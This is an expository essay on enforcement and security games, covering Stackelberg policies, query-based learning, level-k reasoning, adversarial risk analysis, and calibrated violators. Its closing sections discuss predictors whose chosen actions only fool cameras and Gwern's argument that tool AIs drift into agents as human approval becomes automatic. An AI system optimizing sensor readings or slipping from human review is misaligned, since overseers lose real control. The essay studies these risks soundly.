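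The Stackelberg and Nash policies can also differ when an attacker can strike several sites at once. In another of the paper's examples, the attacker strikes two of three targets, and the defender has one guard. The defender loses 11 from an attack on the first target if it is unguarded and 10 if it is guarded. An attack on either of the other targets causes a loss of 3 if it is unguarded and no loss if it is guarded. A guard at the first target does little to reduce the loss from an attack, but can deter the attack if the attacker can see how often the guard is there. Under the Stackelberg policy, the guard is at the first target two thirds of the time, so the attacker strikes the other two and the expected loss is 5. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender never guards the first target, the attacker always strikes it, and the expected loss is 12.5.

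Korzhyk and colleagues tested how often such differences arise by generating 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. With a single attack and inflexible patrols, the Stackelberg policy was generally part of some Nash equilibrium in more than 94 percent of games, and the exceptions disappeared as the number of available tours increased. With two or three simultaneous attacks, the Stackelberg and Nash policies differed in a large share of games. Because the payoffs were random, these percentages are weak evidence of how often real agencies face the difficult cases.

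### Several types of violator

An enforcer often faces violators with different payoffs and must choose one policy for all of them. Suppose some violators would gain 10 from an undetected violation at A, instead of 4, but are otherwise like the original one. These greedier violators switch to B only when c exceeds 0.75. If the inspector sets c just above 0.6, she loses about 1.8 to each ordinary violator and 4 to each greedier one. If she sets it just above 0.75, all of them choose B and she loses 2.25 to each. The higher value is better if greedier violators make up more than about 20 percent of the total.

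With two types and two sites, the enforcer can check each possibility by hand. In general, she needs a separate linear program for each combination of the types' responses. If 20 types each have three actions, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. In the two-site game, a single number c describes the whole policy, which rules out most combinations, but this shortcut isn't available with many sites. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best policy against several types is NP-hard.

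Approximation doesn't help much in the worst case. In *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala considered games in which the enforcer's payoffs are never negative. If she picks one of the τ types at random and adopts the best policy against that type alone, she is guaranteed an average of at least 1/τ of the best possible payoff. The paper shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more unless P = NP, even if each type has only two actions. If the enforcer doesn't know how common each type is and wants the best guarantee against all of them, no efficient algorithm can reliably tell a game in which she can guarantee a payoff of 1 from one in which she can guarantee only 0.

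These results describe the hardest games, which real agencies may never face. The system at Los Angeles airport used a model with several attacker types. Its designers solved it with mixed-integer programming, which can take exponential time but was fast enough for their problem.

### Finding the best policy by asking questions

So far the inspector has known the violator's payoffs. Suppose instead that she knows only her own losses, but has a forecaster who can tell her only what the violator will do if she adopts a given c. She also knows that inspecting a site more often makes it less attractive. So there must be a value of c below which the violator goes to A and above which it doesn't, and she can find it by binary search.

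She asks about c = 0.5, and the answer is A, so the switch is above 0.5. At 0.75 the answer is B, so the switch is below 0.75. The next three answers are B at 0.625, A at 0.5625 and A at about 0.594. Each answer halves the remaining range. After ten questions she knows the switch lies between 0.5996 and 0.6006, a range less than 0.001 wide. She sets c at the upper end, because at the lower end the violator would still go to A and she would lose 4. Her loss is about 1.802, compared with 1.8 if she had known the payoffs from the start.

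The enforcer has learned only where the violator switches. Many other sets of payoffs would give the same switch at 0.6, and she can't tell which set is the true one, but she doesn't need to. Forecasting gets harder as her search approaches 0.6, because the two sites become worth almost the same to the violator. At the last value she asks about, the violator's gains at A and B differ by less than 0.006.

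Most research on this problem has no forecaster, so the enforcer learns how the violator responds to a policy by adopting it, which can lead to large losses. If the inspector tried each of her ten values for a day, she would lose about 31 in total, compared with 18 for ten days at the best policy. Letchford and colleagues concede that such losses may be too large for real security agencies. A forecaster who can predict the same responses spares the enforcer these losses, but the enforcer needs as many forecasts as it would have needed trials.

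### How the number of questions grows

A single number describes a policy for two sites, but more sites require more numbers. For three sites, the possible policies fill a triangle, and the borders where the violator switches from one site to another are lines across it. With more sites, these borders have more dimensions. A binary search between two policies still finds a point on a border, but it may not be the border the enforcer was looking for, because the violator may choose a third site under some of the policies in between.

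Letchford and colleagues gave the first algorithm for this general problem. The enforcer first asks about random policies until she has seen every response that is common enough to matter. She keeps an overestimate of the region of policies that leads to each response. When two overestimates overlap, she asks about a policy that lies in both. The answer shows that at least one overestimate is too large, and she then uses binary search to find a point on a border she didn't know about. She asks about policies close to that point to work out which way the border runs, and corrects her overestimates. Once none of them overlap, she knows all the relevant conditional forecasts and can solve the linear programs.

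If the enforcer has m possible plans and the violator n actions, the number of questions is at most of the order of

F n log n + m n² L.

F is 1 divided by the smallest relevant region's share of all policies, and L is the number of binary digits of precision required. The first term comes from finding each region by random sampling. The second comes from locating the borders between regions, since there can be about n²/2 of them and the enforcer needs around m binary searches to fix each one. The result assumes that no two borders coincide, and that the violator either is new each time or cares only about the present, so it has no reason to give misleading answers.

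F can be very large. If one response is correct for only a millionth of all policies, the enforcer needs about a million random questions on average to find it. In the worst case, the smallest region shrinks exponentially as the game grows, so the number of questions grows exponentially.

In security games the enforcer needs far fewer questions, because a site's value to the violator depends only on how well that site is covered. In 2019 Peng and colleagues reduced the number of questions to the order of n³ for n sites. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) reduced it to roughly n, apart from logarithmic factors, and showed that this is close to the best possible. For 100 sites, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a reduction from a million questions to 100.

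The improvement relies on an earlier proof by Korzhyk and colleagues that the best policy also minimizes the violator's best gain. Earlier algorithms treated each site as a separate problem and mapped the policies that would send the violator there. Haghtalab and colleagues instead search for the single policy that minimizes this gain. If the enforcer asks about a policy and learns that the violator would go to site 7, then site 7 can't be worth more to the violator under the best policy than under this one. More coverage makes a site less profitable, so the best policy must cover site 7 at least as much. The enforcer discards every policy that covers it less and asks about the center of what remains. Each answer cuts the remaining volume by a constant factor or removes a site from the search. At the end, the enforcer asks further questions to find where she can reduce coverage without attracting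 the violator. The binary search in the two-site example works the same way, since an answer of A at c = 0.5 means that the best c is at least 0.5.

This method also requires that a small change in coverage not change the violator's payoff too much or too little. Any site the violator would ever choose must remain its best choice over some minimum range of coverage. The enforcer must be able to reduce coverage at one site without affecting the others, which rules out tours like those of the air marshals.

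### Where the number of questions becomes exponential

Outside security games, Peng and colleagues proved that the number of questions must grow exponentially in the worst case if the number of enforcer plans and the number of violator actions both grow. Their algorithm matches this limit, but it needs strong assumptions. No region can be too small, no two borders can coincide, and no more than m borders can meet at one point. The violator must also break ties in whatever way the algorithm requires.

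Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, found games in which Peng's algorithm fails even when all these assumptions hold. They also found that it can ask exponentially many questions if it happens to choose a policy that takes a huge number of digits to write down. A binary search that starts from such a policy may have to distinguish between points that are extremely close together. Their own algorithm avoids the problem by drawing random policies from a grid. A finer grid makes it more likely that the algorithm will finish, but each search then takes more questions. It does without all of the earlier assumptions and finds an optimal policy with probability at least 1 − ζ, using at most about

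n² (m⁷ L log(1/ζ) + C(m + n, m))

questions, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors. L is now the number of digits in the violator's payoffs. C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from m + n, and it limits how many corners a region can have. The algorithm has to check the corners to be sure that it has found the whole region.

The exponential growth comes from this last term. It is 231 with two plans for the enforcer and 20 actions for the violator, and about 138 billion with 20 of each. If either number stays fixed while the other grows, the total remains polynomial, though m⁷ is large even for modest m. One inspector with 20 sites has 20 plans and faces 20 actions, so the general bound allows for billions of questions, while the method of Haghtalab and colleagues needs only a modest multiple of 20. An enforcer who knows she is in a security game can therefore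 ask far fewer questions, even if she knows none of the violator's payoffs.

Letchford and colleagues showed that an enforcer facing a mix of violators can find the best policy with 2τ long trials if she knows the payoffs of all τ possible types but not how common each type is. In each trial, she keeps one policy in place until she has learned how often the violators take each action. When only one type responds differently to two policies, she can work out that type's share of the population from the difference in how often violators take each action.

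If the enforcer knows neither the payoffs nor the shares, how much she loses depends enormously on what she can observe. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) measures her regret, the total payoff she loses over many rounds compared with using the best policy throughout. The paper constructs games in which, if she sees only the action each violator takes, her regret is at least of the order of 2<sup>2L</sup>, where L is again the number of digits in the payoffs. For 32-digit binary payoffs this is 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 18 billion billion. The games are small, with fixed numbers of actions and types. Each has a tiny region of policies under which every type does what the enforcer wants. Policies outside that region produce the same observations wherever the region lies, so she can do little but try one candidate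 region after another.

If the enforcer also learns each violator's type after it acts, the algorithm keeps her regret to the order of √T over T rounds. Quadrupling the number of rounds then only about doubles her regret, so her average loss per round approaches that of the best policy. The algorithm learns the responses of each common type separately and ignores types that are too rare to matter yet. A forecast that 70 percent of violators will move to B may therefore be much less useful than one that also identifies which types will move.

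## What if the violator must guess the policy?

So far the violator has known c. A violator that can't observe the patrols has to forecast what the enforcer will do and choose its site based on that forecast. To predict the violator's choice, the enforcer must therefore predict that forecast.

If the inspector raises c from 0.5 to 0.7 and the violator can't see the change, it still goes to the same site. Every row of her table of conditional forecasts therefore lists the same site. She still can't treat the violator's choice as independent of her reasoning, because to guess c, the violator has to guess how she reasons, including how she reasons about the violator.

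### Level-k reasoning

Level-k models stop this regress by giving each player a finite depth of reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think about its opponent, and picks at random or takes whatever stands out. A level-1 player assumes that its opponent is at level 0 and responds optimally, a level-2 player assumes that its opponent is at level 1, and so on. If a<sup>(k)</sup> is the action of a level-k player and BR stands for best response, then

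a<sup>(k)</sup> = BR(a<sup>(k−1)</sup>).

Each player above level 0 acts rationally on its belief about the opponent, but the belief may be false.

Suppose a level-0 violator goes to A, where an undetected violation pays most. A level-1 inspector expects this and guards A. A level-2 violator expects the inspector at A and goes to B, a level-3 inspector guards B, and a level-4 violator returns to A. The table below lists violators by how many of the inspector's replies they have anticipated, so its rows are the violators at levels 0, 2, 4 and 6.

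| Replies anticipated | Violator goes to | Inspector should guard | Her loss if she is wrong by one reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A | 3 |
| 1 | B | B | 10 |
| 2 | A | A | 3 |
| 3 | B | B | 10 |

This is the same chasing cycle, except that the players reason through it instead of acting it out. The inspector catches the violator every day if she judges exactly how many replies the violator thinks through, but if she is off by one in either direction, she forecasts the wrong site and never catches it.

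Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed a variant in which the forecast reverses less easily. A player who takes k steps of reasoning assumes that the others are spread over all the lower steps, and knows the relative proportions correctly. The proportions follow a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e<sup>−τ</sup>τ<sup>k</sup>/k!,

where τ is the average number of steps. This form follows if the ratio of k-step players to (k−1)-step players is proportional to 1/k, which is plausible if working memory makes each extra step harder. With τ = 1.5, about 22 percent of players take no steps, 33 percent take one, 25 percent take two and 20 percent take more.

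In the two-site example, suppose step-0 violators go to A and step-0 inspectors pick a site at random. A step-1 violator expects c = 0.5 and also goes to A. A step-2 violator expects a mixture of random inspectors and step-1 inspectors, who guard A. With τ = 1.5, this mixture averages c = 0.8, so the violator goes to B. Violators at higher steps expect even more coverage of A and also go to B. About 56 percent of all violators therefore go to A. An inspector who knows this should guard A every day, and she loses about 1.33 on average.

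Camerer and colleagues preferred their model partly because the narrower assumption that everyone else is exactly one step behind gives implausible results in some games. In a market-entry game, it makes players at even steps do the opposite of players at odd steps. Average entry then jumps at one level of demand, whereas entry in experiments rises smoothly with demand.

### How deeply people reason

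The best-known measurements come from a guessing game in Nagel (1995), *Unraveling in Guessing Games*. Each person in a group of 15 to 18 chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to p times the group's average won 20 marks, then about $13. Nagel ran three sessions with p = 1/2, four with p = 2/3 and three with p = 4/3. When p is below 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. Someone who expects the others to choose at random, with an average of 50, should choose about 50p. Someone who expects the others to choose about 50p should choose about 50p².

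First-round choices averaged 27 with p = 1/2 and 37 with p = 2/3, and nobody in those sessions chose 0. Almost half of the choices were close to step 1 or step 2 (33 or 22 for p = 2/3). Only 6 to 10 percent were at step 3 or higher. Deeper reasoning would not have helped much, because the best choice in the p = 1/2 sessions was about 13.5, close to the step-2 choice of 12.5.

Each group played four rounds, and when p was below 1, players' choices fell from round to round. But when Nagel measured depth of reasoning from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common depth was still step 2. Players chose lower numbers because they started from a lower number each round, and Nagel found little sign that they were reasoning more deeply.

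Camerer and colleagues fitted their model to 24 data sets from such games and found a median τ of 1.61. Values between 1 and 2 also fit the results of nearly 100 games of various kinds. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2013) surveyed this research in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* and concluded that level-k and cognitive hierarchy models often predict people's first responses to a game better than equilibrium does.

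*General Social Agents* (2025) describes a game that Arad and Rubinstein designed to reveal players' depth of reasoning. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a bonus of 20 shekels. A player who ignores the bonus requests 20, a player who expects that requests 19, and each further step of reasoning lowers the request by one. As in the two-site example, no pair of fixed actions is stable. Each player does best by requesting one shekel less than the other, until one requests 11 and the other does best by going back to 20.

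For the two-site inspector, the average depth matters less than whether the violator anticipates an even or odd number of replies. If violators' depths in the table above followed the Poisson proportions with τ = 1.5, about 52 percent would go to A and 48 percent to B. The inspector could barely predict where any particular violator would go, but guarding A would still be worthwhile because 52 percent is well above the 3/13 threshold. If she guarded A every day, she would lose about 1.42 on average, less than the 1.8 she loses to a violator that knows the best policy.

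That advantage depends on violators being new to the game and on a correct guess about what level-0 violators do. The laboratory evidence comes mostly from people playing a game for the first time. An experienced smuggler has had time to learn, and how deeply they reason in a guessing game may poorly predict how deeply they reason when choosing a landing site.

### How deeply language models reason

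Measurements on language models matter to an enforcer who may face AI violators or who wants to use a model as the forecaster. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which leading models guessed about 18 in guessing games, while people guessed about 37. In Nagel's game with p = 2/3, a guess of 18 would lie between steps 2 and 3.

Teo's own experiments used Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, in 360 combinations of size and other settings. In a repeated game where players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot, people typically contribute less as the rounds go on. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size, and the models kept contributing even when told that a round was the last. Teo concludes that such a model retrieves a fixed level for a type of game and doesn't revise it during play. A violator like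 that would be easy to catch in the two-site example, since it would keep going to the same site after the inspector had moved there. However, Teo's paper is a working draft about one model family, and it cites Affonso's benchmark of 25 models, in which models did stop cooperating in the last round.

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested reasoning up to level 10. They point out that many games can't reveal a player's depth of reasoning because different levels lead to the same action. In one negotiation game from earlier research, a level-2 player makes the same proposal as a level-0 player. The two-site game has the same defect, since a violator at A may have anticipated zero, two or four replies. Zhang and Sarkar therefore built one new game and adapted three familiar ones so that each level required a different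 action, with one exception at level 10.

They gave these games to Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. When the researchers described the opponent's level, three of the models chose the correct action in 71 to 93 percent of trials, depending on the game. Sonnet chose it in only 41 to 54 percent, but was within one level in at least 91 percent. It computed the individual best responses correctly and usually stopped one step short. That would be a small error in a guessing game, but in the two-site example it sends the inspector to the wrong site.

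The models did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past actions. Even when those actions contained little noise, accuracy ranged from less than 3 percent in a bargaining game to between 80 and 91 percent in the modified 11–20 game. Models were more often right when their written reasoning considered what the opponent expected them to do. Newer models may do better. An enforcer usually has only past actions to go on, so these lower scores are more relevant to her than the scores for opponents whose level is known.

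### Forecasts from uncertain payoffs

Level-k models allow for limited reasoning but usually treat the violator's payoffs as known. Adversarial risk analysis, which Rios Insua, Rios and Banks introduced in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009), allows the enforcer to be uncertain about both the violator's reasoning and his payoffs. In a later overview, *Adversarial risk analysis*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2022) present it as a decision-theoretic alternative to game theory. The analyst states her beliefs about the violator's payoffs, capabilities and way of reasoning, then solves the violator's decision problem to get a probability for each action.

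Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, show how to do this for several kinds of conflict between a defender and an attacker. If the attacker observes the defense, the defender begins with a probability distribution over the attacker's payoffs and beliefs. She draws a set of values from it, finds the best attack against a given defense d for an attacker with those values, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of draws in which attack a is best gives her p(a | d), the probability of a if she adopts d. She then chooses the d that maximizes

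Σ<sub>a</sub> p(a | d) u(d, a),

where u(d, a) is her expected utility when defense d meets attack a.

These conditional forecasts give probabilities instead of naming a single action. The probabilities come only from the defender's uncertainty, because the attacker in each draw takes its best option. Rios and Rios Insua contrast this with an earlier proposal by Paté-Cornell and Guikema, which made the probability of each attack proportional to its value to the attacker. In the two-site example with c = 0.55, site A is worth 0.7 to the violator and site B is worth 0.2. The earlier method would therefore give A a probability of 78 percent, but a violator that maximizes its expected gain would always choose A.

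Now suppose the inspector doesn't know exactly what an undetected violation at A is worth to the violator. She thinks any value between 3 and 5 is equally likely, so her average estimate is still 4. If the value is G, the violator prefers A when

G(1 − c) − 2c > −2 + 4c,

or when G exceeds (6c − 2)/(1 − c). She can work out the probability of each choice from this formula without simulation.

| If she adopts c = | Probability that the violator goes to A | Her expected loss |
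|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 74% | 3.56 |
| 0.60 | 50% | 2.90 |
| 0.62 | 24% | 2.32 |
| 0.64 | 0% | 1.92 |

Her best policy is c = 7/11, or about 0.636, which gives her a loss of about 1.91. At that value, even the greediest violator she considers possible no longer prefers A. Using only her average estimate, she would have set c close to 0.6 and faced an even chance of a violation at A. The calculation is like the earlier one for several types of violator, except that the percentages now describe her uncertainty about a single violator.

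The enforcer doesn't need to know how deeply the violator reasons if it can see her policy c. If it can't, her forecast must also include a distribution over what the violator expects her to do.

### Where to cut off the recursion

Rios and Rios Insua illustrate the simultaneous case with a government deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. The terrorists don't know the government's decision when they choose whether to attempt a hijacking. To forecast their choice, the government must estimate how likely they think marshals are. Their belief depends on how they analyze the government's problem, which depends on how likely they think the government considers a hijacking, and so on.

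The defender follows this chain until she runs out of information. At the next level she uses a broad distribution to express her ignorance, then works back up the chain. In the example, she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the terrorists can analyze her decision. If they can, she ends the chain at the probability they think she assigns to a hijacking, treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If they can't, she knows less about how they reason, but believes they put the chance of marshals at about 75 percent.

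A simulation of 10,000 draws gave an 84 percent chance of a hijacking attempt by the first group and a 39 percent chance by the second. The weighted average of the two is 75 percent. The enforcer's expected utility is then 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without, so she uses marshals.

Game theorists object to the source of these probabilities. According to Rios and Rios Insua, the main objection, which they trace to John Harsanyi, is that the probabilities of an adversary's actions are hard to assess. In an equilibrium, the probabilities follow from both sides' payoffs. If an analyst stops the recursion early, part of the answer comes from a distribution she chose herself. She may also be assuming that her opponent reasons less deeply than she does, which is risky when the opponent has a strong incentive to think one step further.

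Bayesians reply that equilibrium analysis also stops the recursion with an assumption, and a less realistic one. The usual assumption is common knowledge, meaning that both sides know the payoffs and beliefs, know that the other knows them, and so on without end. Harsanyi's own extension of game theory lets each side have private information, but both sides must still start with the same probabilities for what that information might be. Rios and Rios Insua consider this implausible in counterterrorism, where each side tries to hide what it knows. A game can also have several equilibria, with no clear way to tell which one the opponent has in mind.

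They also require a sensitivity test. If the recommendation changes when the analyst uses a different distribution at the cutoff, she should collect more intelligence before relying on it. The marshals example passes a simple version of this test. With the payoffs given, marshals are the better choice whenever the chance of a hijacking attempt exceeds about 31 percent. The chance is above that level for both groups, so even a large error in their relative shares would not change the decision.

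The two-site example fails the test. Suppose the inspector stops early and assumes that the violator's guess about c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The violator goes to A if its guess is below 0.6, so she expects a violation at A with probability 0.6 and guards A. Now suppose she goes one step further and assumes that the violator is just as uncertain about her estimate of q, the probability of a violation at A. To the violator, her estimate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She would guard A whenever it exceeded 3/13, so the violator expects her there with probability 10/13. Because that is above 0.6, the violator goes to B, and the inspector should guard B.

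Neither cutoff is obviously better, and the enforcer could lose 10 a day by choosing the wrong one. Without more information about how the violator reasons, she could use the worst-case policy and lose 2.31, or publish c and lose only about 1.8. The Bayesian method is therefore most useful when the decision doesn't depend on the last few steps of the recursion. When it does, she can at least use the method to identify what she needs to find out.

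### When only some violators see the policy

Many enforcers fall between these two cases because violators sometimes discover their policies. Rothschild, McLay and Guikema (2012), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis with Incomplete Information*, combined adversarial risk analysis with level-k reasoning to handle such cases. In their illustration, the attacker learns about the defender's countermeasures with a probability below one before deciding whether and how to attack. They argue that the level-k approach needs only modest computation and relatively few expert judgments.

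In the two-site example, let r be the probability that the violator sees c. If it doesn't, it behaves like the level-0 violator and goes to A. When c is below 0.6, the violator goes to A in either case, so the inspector should raise c at least that far. From there on, a violator that sees the policy goes to B, and her expected loss is

3cr + 10(1 − c)(1 − r) = 10(1 − r) + (13r − 10)c.

If r is greater than 10/13 (about 77 percent), the loss grows with c, so her best policy is c = 0.6, or slightly more to break the tie. If r is less than 10/13, the loss shrinks as c grows, so she should guard A every day.

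| Probability r that the violator sees c | Best c | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10/13 | anything from 0.6 to 1 | 2.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.02 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The best policy jumps from 1 to 0.6 at a single value of r, so a small error in estimating r can lead to a very different policy. Near the jump, the error adds little to the enforcer's expected loss, because both policies have almost the same expected loss. Her loss is highest at the jump, where it equals the worst-case loss. At r = 0.77, she can't count on enough violators seeing c to steer them to B, or on enough not seeing it to catch them at A.

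The inspector can also use the table to decide whether to publish her policy. If publication lets every violator see c, she loses 1.8 a day. If she doesn't publish and r is below 10/13, she guards A and loses 3r. She should therefore publish if r is above 0.6 but not if it is lower. This advice assumes that uninformed violators go to A. If they expect her to guard A, they go to B instead. With r = 0.5, she would then lose 3 a day by guarding A, rather than the 1.5 she expected.

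A violator may also see only part of a policy. In another example from Rios and Rios Insua, the defender has secretly split her resources evenly between two sites, and can then move some of them in view of the attacker. She believes that the attacker overestimates how much is at Site 1. After modelling what the attacker would infer from each possible move, she shifts 15 percent of the total to Site 2. She predicts a 94 percent probability that the attacker will then go to Site 2.

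The chance that an attack fails equals the share of resources at the attacked site, so her move raises her estimate of that chance from 50 to about 63 percent. A larger shift would give the attacker too strong a hint that Site 1 was now the weaker one. Her result depends on where she stopped the recursion, because an attacker who worked out her move would strike Site 1, where an attack fails only 35 percent of the time.

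### Violators that learn to forecast

A violator that meets the same enforcer repeatedly can learn from past patrols instead of relying on introspection. How much this helps depends on how well it learns. Suppose it forecasts c by averaging all past coverage and goes to the site that looks better. An inspector who knows this can compute the same average. When the average is above 0.6, the violator goes to B, so she waits there, which lowers the average. When it falls below 0.6, the violator goes to A, so she waits there instead. Apart from any ties, she catches the violator every day, even though its forecasts closely match her long-run average coverage.

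*Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) studies violators that can't be fooled this way because their forecasts are calibrated. Calibration means that on the days when the violator forecasts a coverage of 0.7, the actual coverage averages 0.7, and likewise for every other forecast. The violator in the previous paragraph isn't calibrated, because on the days when it goes to B, it forecasts a coverage of slightly more than 0.6 for A, but the actual coverage is zero.

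The paper proves that, over a long series of encounters with such violators, no enforcer can do better on average than the Stackelberg value, the expected result of the Stackelberg policy. It also proves that a method exists that lets the enforcer achieve that value in the long run, even if she starts without knowing the violator's payoffs.

We can see the first result in the two-site example by grouping the days by the violator's forecast. On days when it forecasts 0.7, the violator goes to B. Because its forecasts are calibrated, the actual coverage of A on those days also averages 0.7. The inspector's loss is linear in coverage, so she loses an average of 2.1 on those days, the same as if she had committed to c = 0.7. In every other group, her average loss also equals the loss from committing to the forecast coverage. No commitment leads to a loss below 1.8, so her overall average can't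 be below 1.8 either.

Varying the coverage from day to day doesn't help her. Suppose she alternates between c = 1 and c = 0.22, which average 0.61. A violator that forecasts 0.61 every day is calibrated and always goes to B, so she loses 1.83 a day on average. A sharper violator that notices the pattern is also calibrated, but it goes to B when c is 1 and to A when c is 0.22, so she loses 5.4 a day on average.

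To achieve the Stackelberg value, the inspector can keep a policy in place long enough that the violator's forecasts have to come close to it. She can then infer from its responses roughly what it would do if it could see the policy, as her binary search requires. How quickly this works depends on how quickly the violator adapts. Haghtalab and colleagues describe a forecasting method whose calibration error over any stretch of n rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. If the inspector chooses c = 0.61, the violator reliably goes to B only once its forecast is accurate to within 0.01. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee requires about 10,000 rounds. At c = 0.7, the forecast can be off by 0.1, which requires about 100 rounds, but she loses 2.1 a day instead of 1.83. An enforcer who expects only a few hundred encounters may therefore do better with a larger margin.

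Calibration could be much harder for a violator that faces many sites, because with a standard method the error grows exponentially with the number of probabilities that describe the policy. Haghtalab and colleagues avoid this by requiring the forecasts to be right on average only within each group of days on which the violator takes the same action. The error then depends on the number of actions the violator has, so a violator choosing among 100 sites doesn't need accurate forecasts for every possible pattern of patrols. It must still learn something about the coverage after each round, and it can't do this over repeated rounds if it strikes only once or goes to prison after its first mistake.

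## Does choosing among conditional forecasts amount to optimizing the policy?

Choosing among conditional forecasts amounts to optimizing the policy if the enforcer has an accurate forecast for every policy and adopts the policy whose forecast scores best. The inspector in the two-site example arrived at the Stackelberg policy this way, with c just above 0.6. People who want an AI enforcer to be strong at forecasting but to optimize its policy only mildly therefore need at least one of these conditions to fail in a way they can control.

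### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises.

1. The enforcer has a conditional forecast for every policy it could adopt.
2. Every forecast is accurate.
3. The score that the enforcer computes from each forecast captures its whole objective.
4. The enforcer adopts the policy with the best score.

An enforcer that chooses the policy with the best forecasted outcome adopts the Stackelberg policy, provided that the conditional forecasts are accurate and the violator can see the policy. The Stackelberg policy is by definition the one that does best once the violator has responded to it, and an accurate conditional forecast includes that response.

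If the inspector has forecasts for only some policies, she still optimizes, but over a shorter list. From the five policies in her original table (0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1), she would choose 0.7 and lose 2.1. If a supervisor had given her a list that stopped at 0.5, she would choose 0.5 and lose 5, more than twice what she would lose by using the worst-case policy without any forecasts.

If some forecasts are wrong, the policy that looks best to her may not be the best one. An error harms her only if it changes which policy looks best. Wrongly predicting A at c = 0.8 does no harm, since she would not have chosen 0.8 anyway, but wrongly predicting B at c = 0.59 leads her to a policy that costs 4.1 a day.

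The premise about the score is easy to overlook because the inspector has so far scored policies by her actual loss. Suppose her agency judges her by arrests instead. When c is just below 0.6, the violator goes to A and she catches it almost 60 percent of the time, but just above 0.6 it goes to B and she catches it only about 40 percent of the time. She therefore makes the most arrests just below 0.6, where she loses about 4 a day. Although all her forecasts are right and she picks the policy with the highest score, she loses more than an inspector who uses the worst-case policy without forecasts.

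A predictor can build the same mistake into its forecasts if it only predicts what sensors will record. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses a predictor trained on camera footage, an example taken from Christiano and colleagues. Someone who always picked the action predicted to produce the most happy people could end up with a world where people only look happy on camera. In a related example, a thief steals a diamond from a vault and puts a screen in front of the security camera, so the footage may look the same as if the diamond were still there. This matters for enforcement because violators have an interest in fooling the sensors. Hubinger and colleagues agree that planning directly with such a predictor would probably require some access to what it has inferred about the world beyond the footage, and they look for safer ways to use it.

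If the enforcer has good forecasts and a good score but doesn't necessarily adopt the top policy, the result depends on its choice rule. An enforcer that accepts any policy that passes a threshold, for example, may get the best one or a much worse one. However mild the enforcer's rule, the table still contains the best policy, and anyone else who obtains the table can find that policy by looking for the smallest loss.

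### Tools and agents

AI researchers have had a version of this dispute since 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized a research institute for neglecting what he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which compares several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take that route or ask for another. He pictured a more powerful tool as a loop that goes through the possible actions, predicts and scores the outcome of each, and reports the action with the highest score.

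*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, quotes Karnofsky's comparison of tools with agents. Both begin by calculating which action would maximize some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains the calculation to a user and lists other actions that scored well. Karnofsky held that programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows it in almost all modern software, and that a program instructed only to calculate and explain has no reason to deceive anyone.

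If we replace "action" with "policy", the loop is the procedure in the four premises. A tool of this kind would compute the inspector's Stackelberg policy and show it to her. It looks for the top score and nothing limits it to small interventions, so its choice rule isn't mild. It is safer because a person decides whether to go ahead, which helps most when the score has left something out. A supervisor who sees the recommendation of c = 0.6 may object that the tool has steered every violation toward the people who live near B, but only if she understands the plan well enough to notice.

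Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that no practical system checks every action. A route planner would estimate the remaining distance and extend only the promising routes, and faster versions of this method don't guarantee finding the best one. He also gave the example of a Rubik's Cube program, which can calculate exactly what any sequence of turns will do but can't identify the shortest solution from that alone. Mathematicians and programmers took about 30 years to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. In problems like this, even with perfect forecasts, most of the work is deciding which candidates to examine.

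He also doubted that a program could easily explain its choice. Deep Blue, the chess computer, could recommend moving a pawn, but the reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. If designers reward a program for explanations that people accept, the program then optimizes people's reactions as well as the plan.

Yudkowsky's reply shows that the first premise will usually fail in large problems, but that doesn't make a system mild. A planner that examines 50 excellent routes out of billions may give better directions than one that examines a million random ones. It has less choosing to do at the end because it already did much of it when drawing up the list.

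### Why tools might become agents

Gwern's essay argues that tools are under pressure to become agents, partly because waiting for people slows them down. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, speeding up everything else can at most double its pace. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly picked among moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, according to the essay, teams increasingly won by exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. A person who can no longer judge the suggestions may approve them automatically, which removes the safeguard Karnofsky relied on.

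Bengio and colleagues observed in 2025 that the leading AI companies were increasingly trying to build general-purpose agents. That fits the economic argument, but it doesn't show that every use of AI will shift toward such agents.

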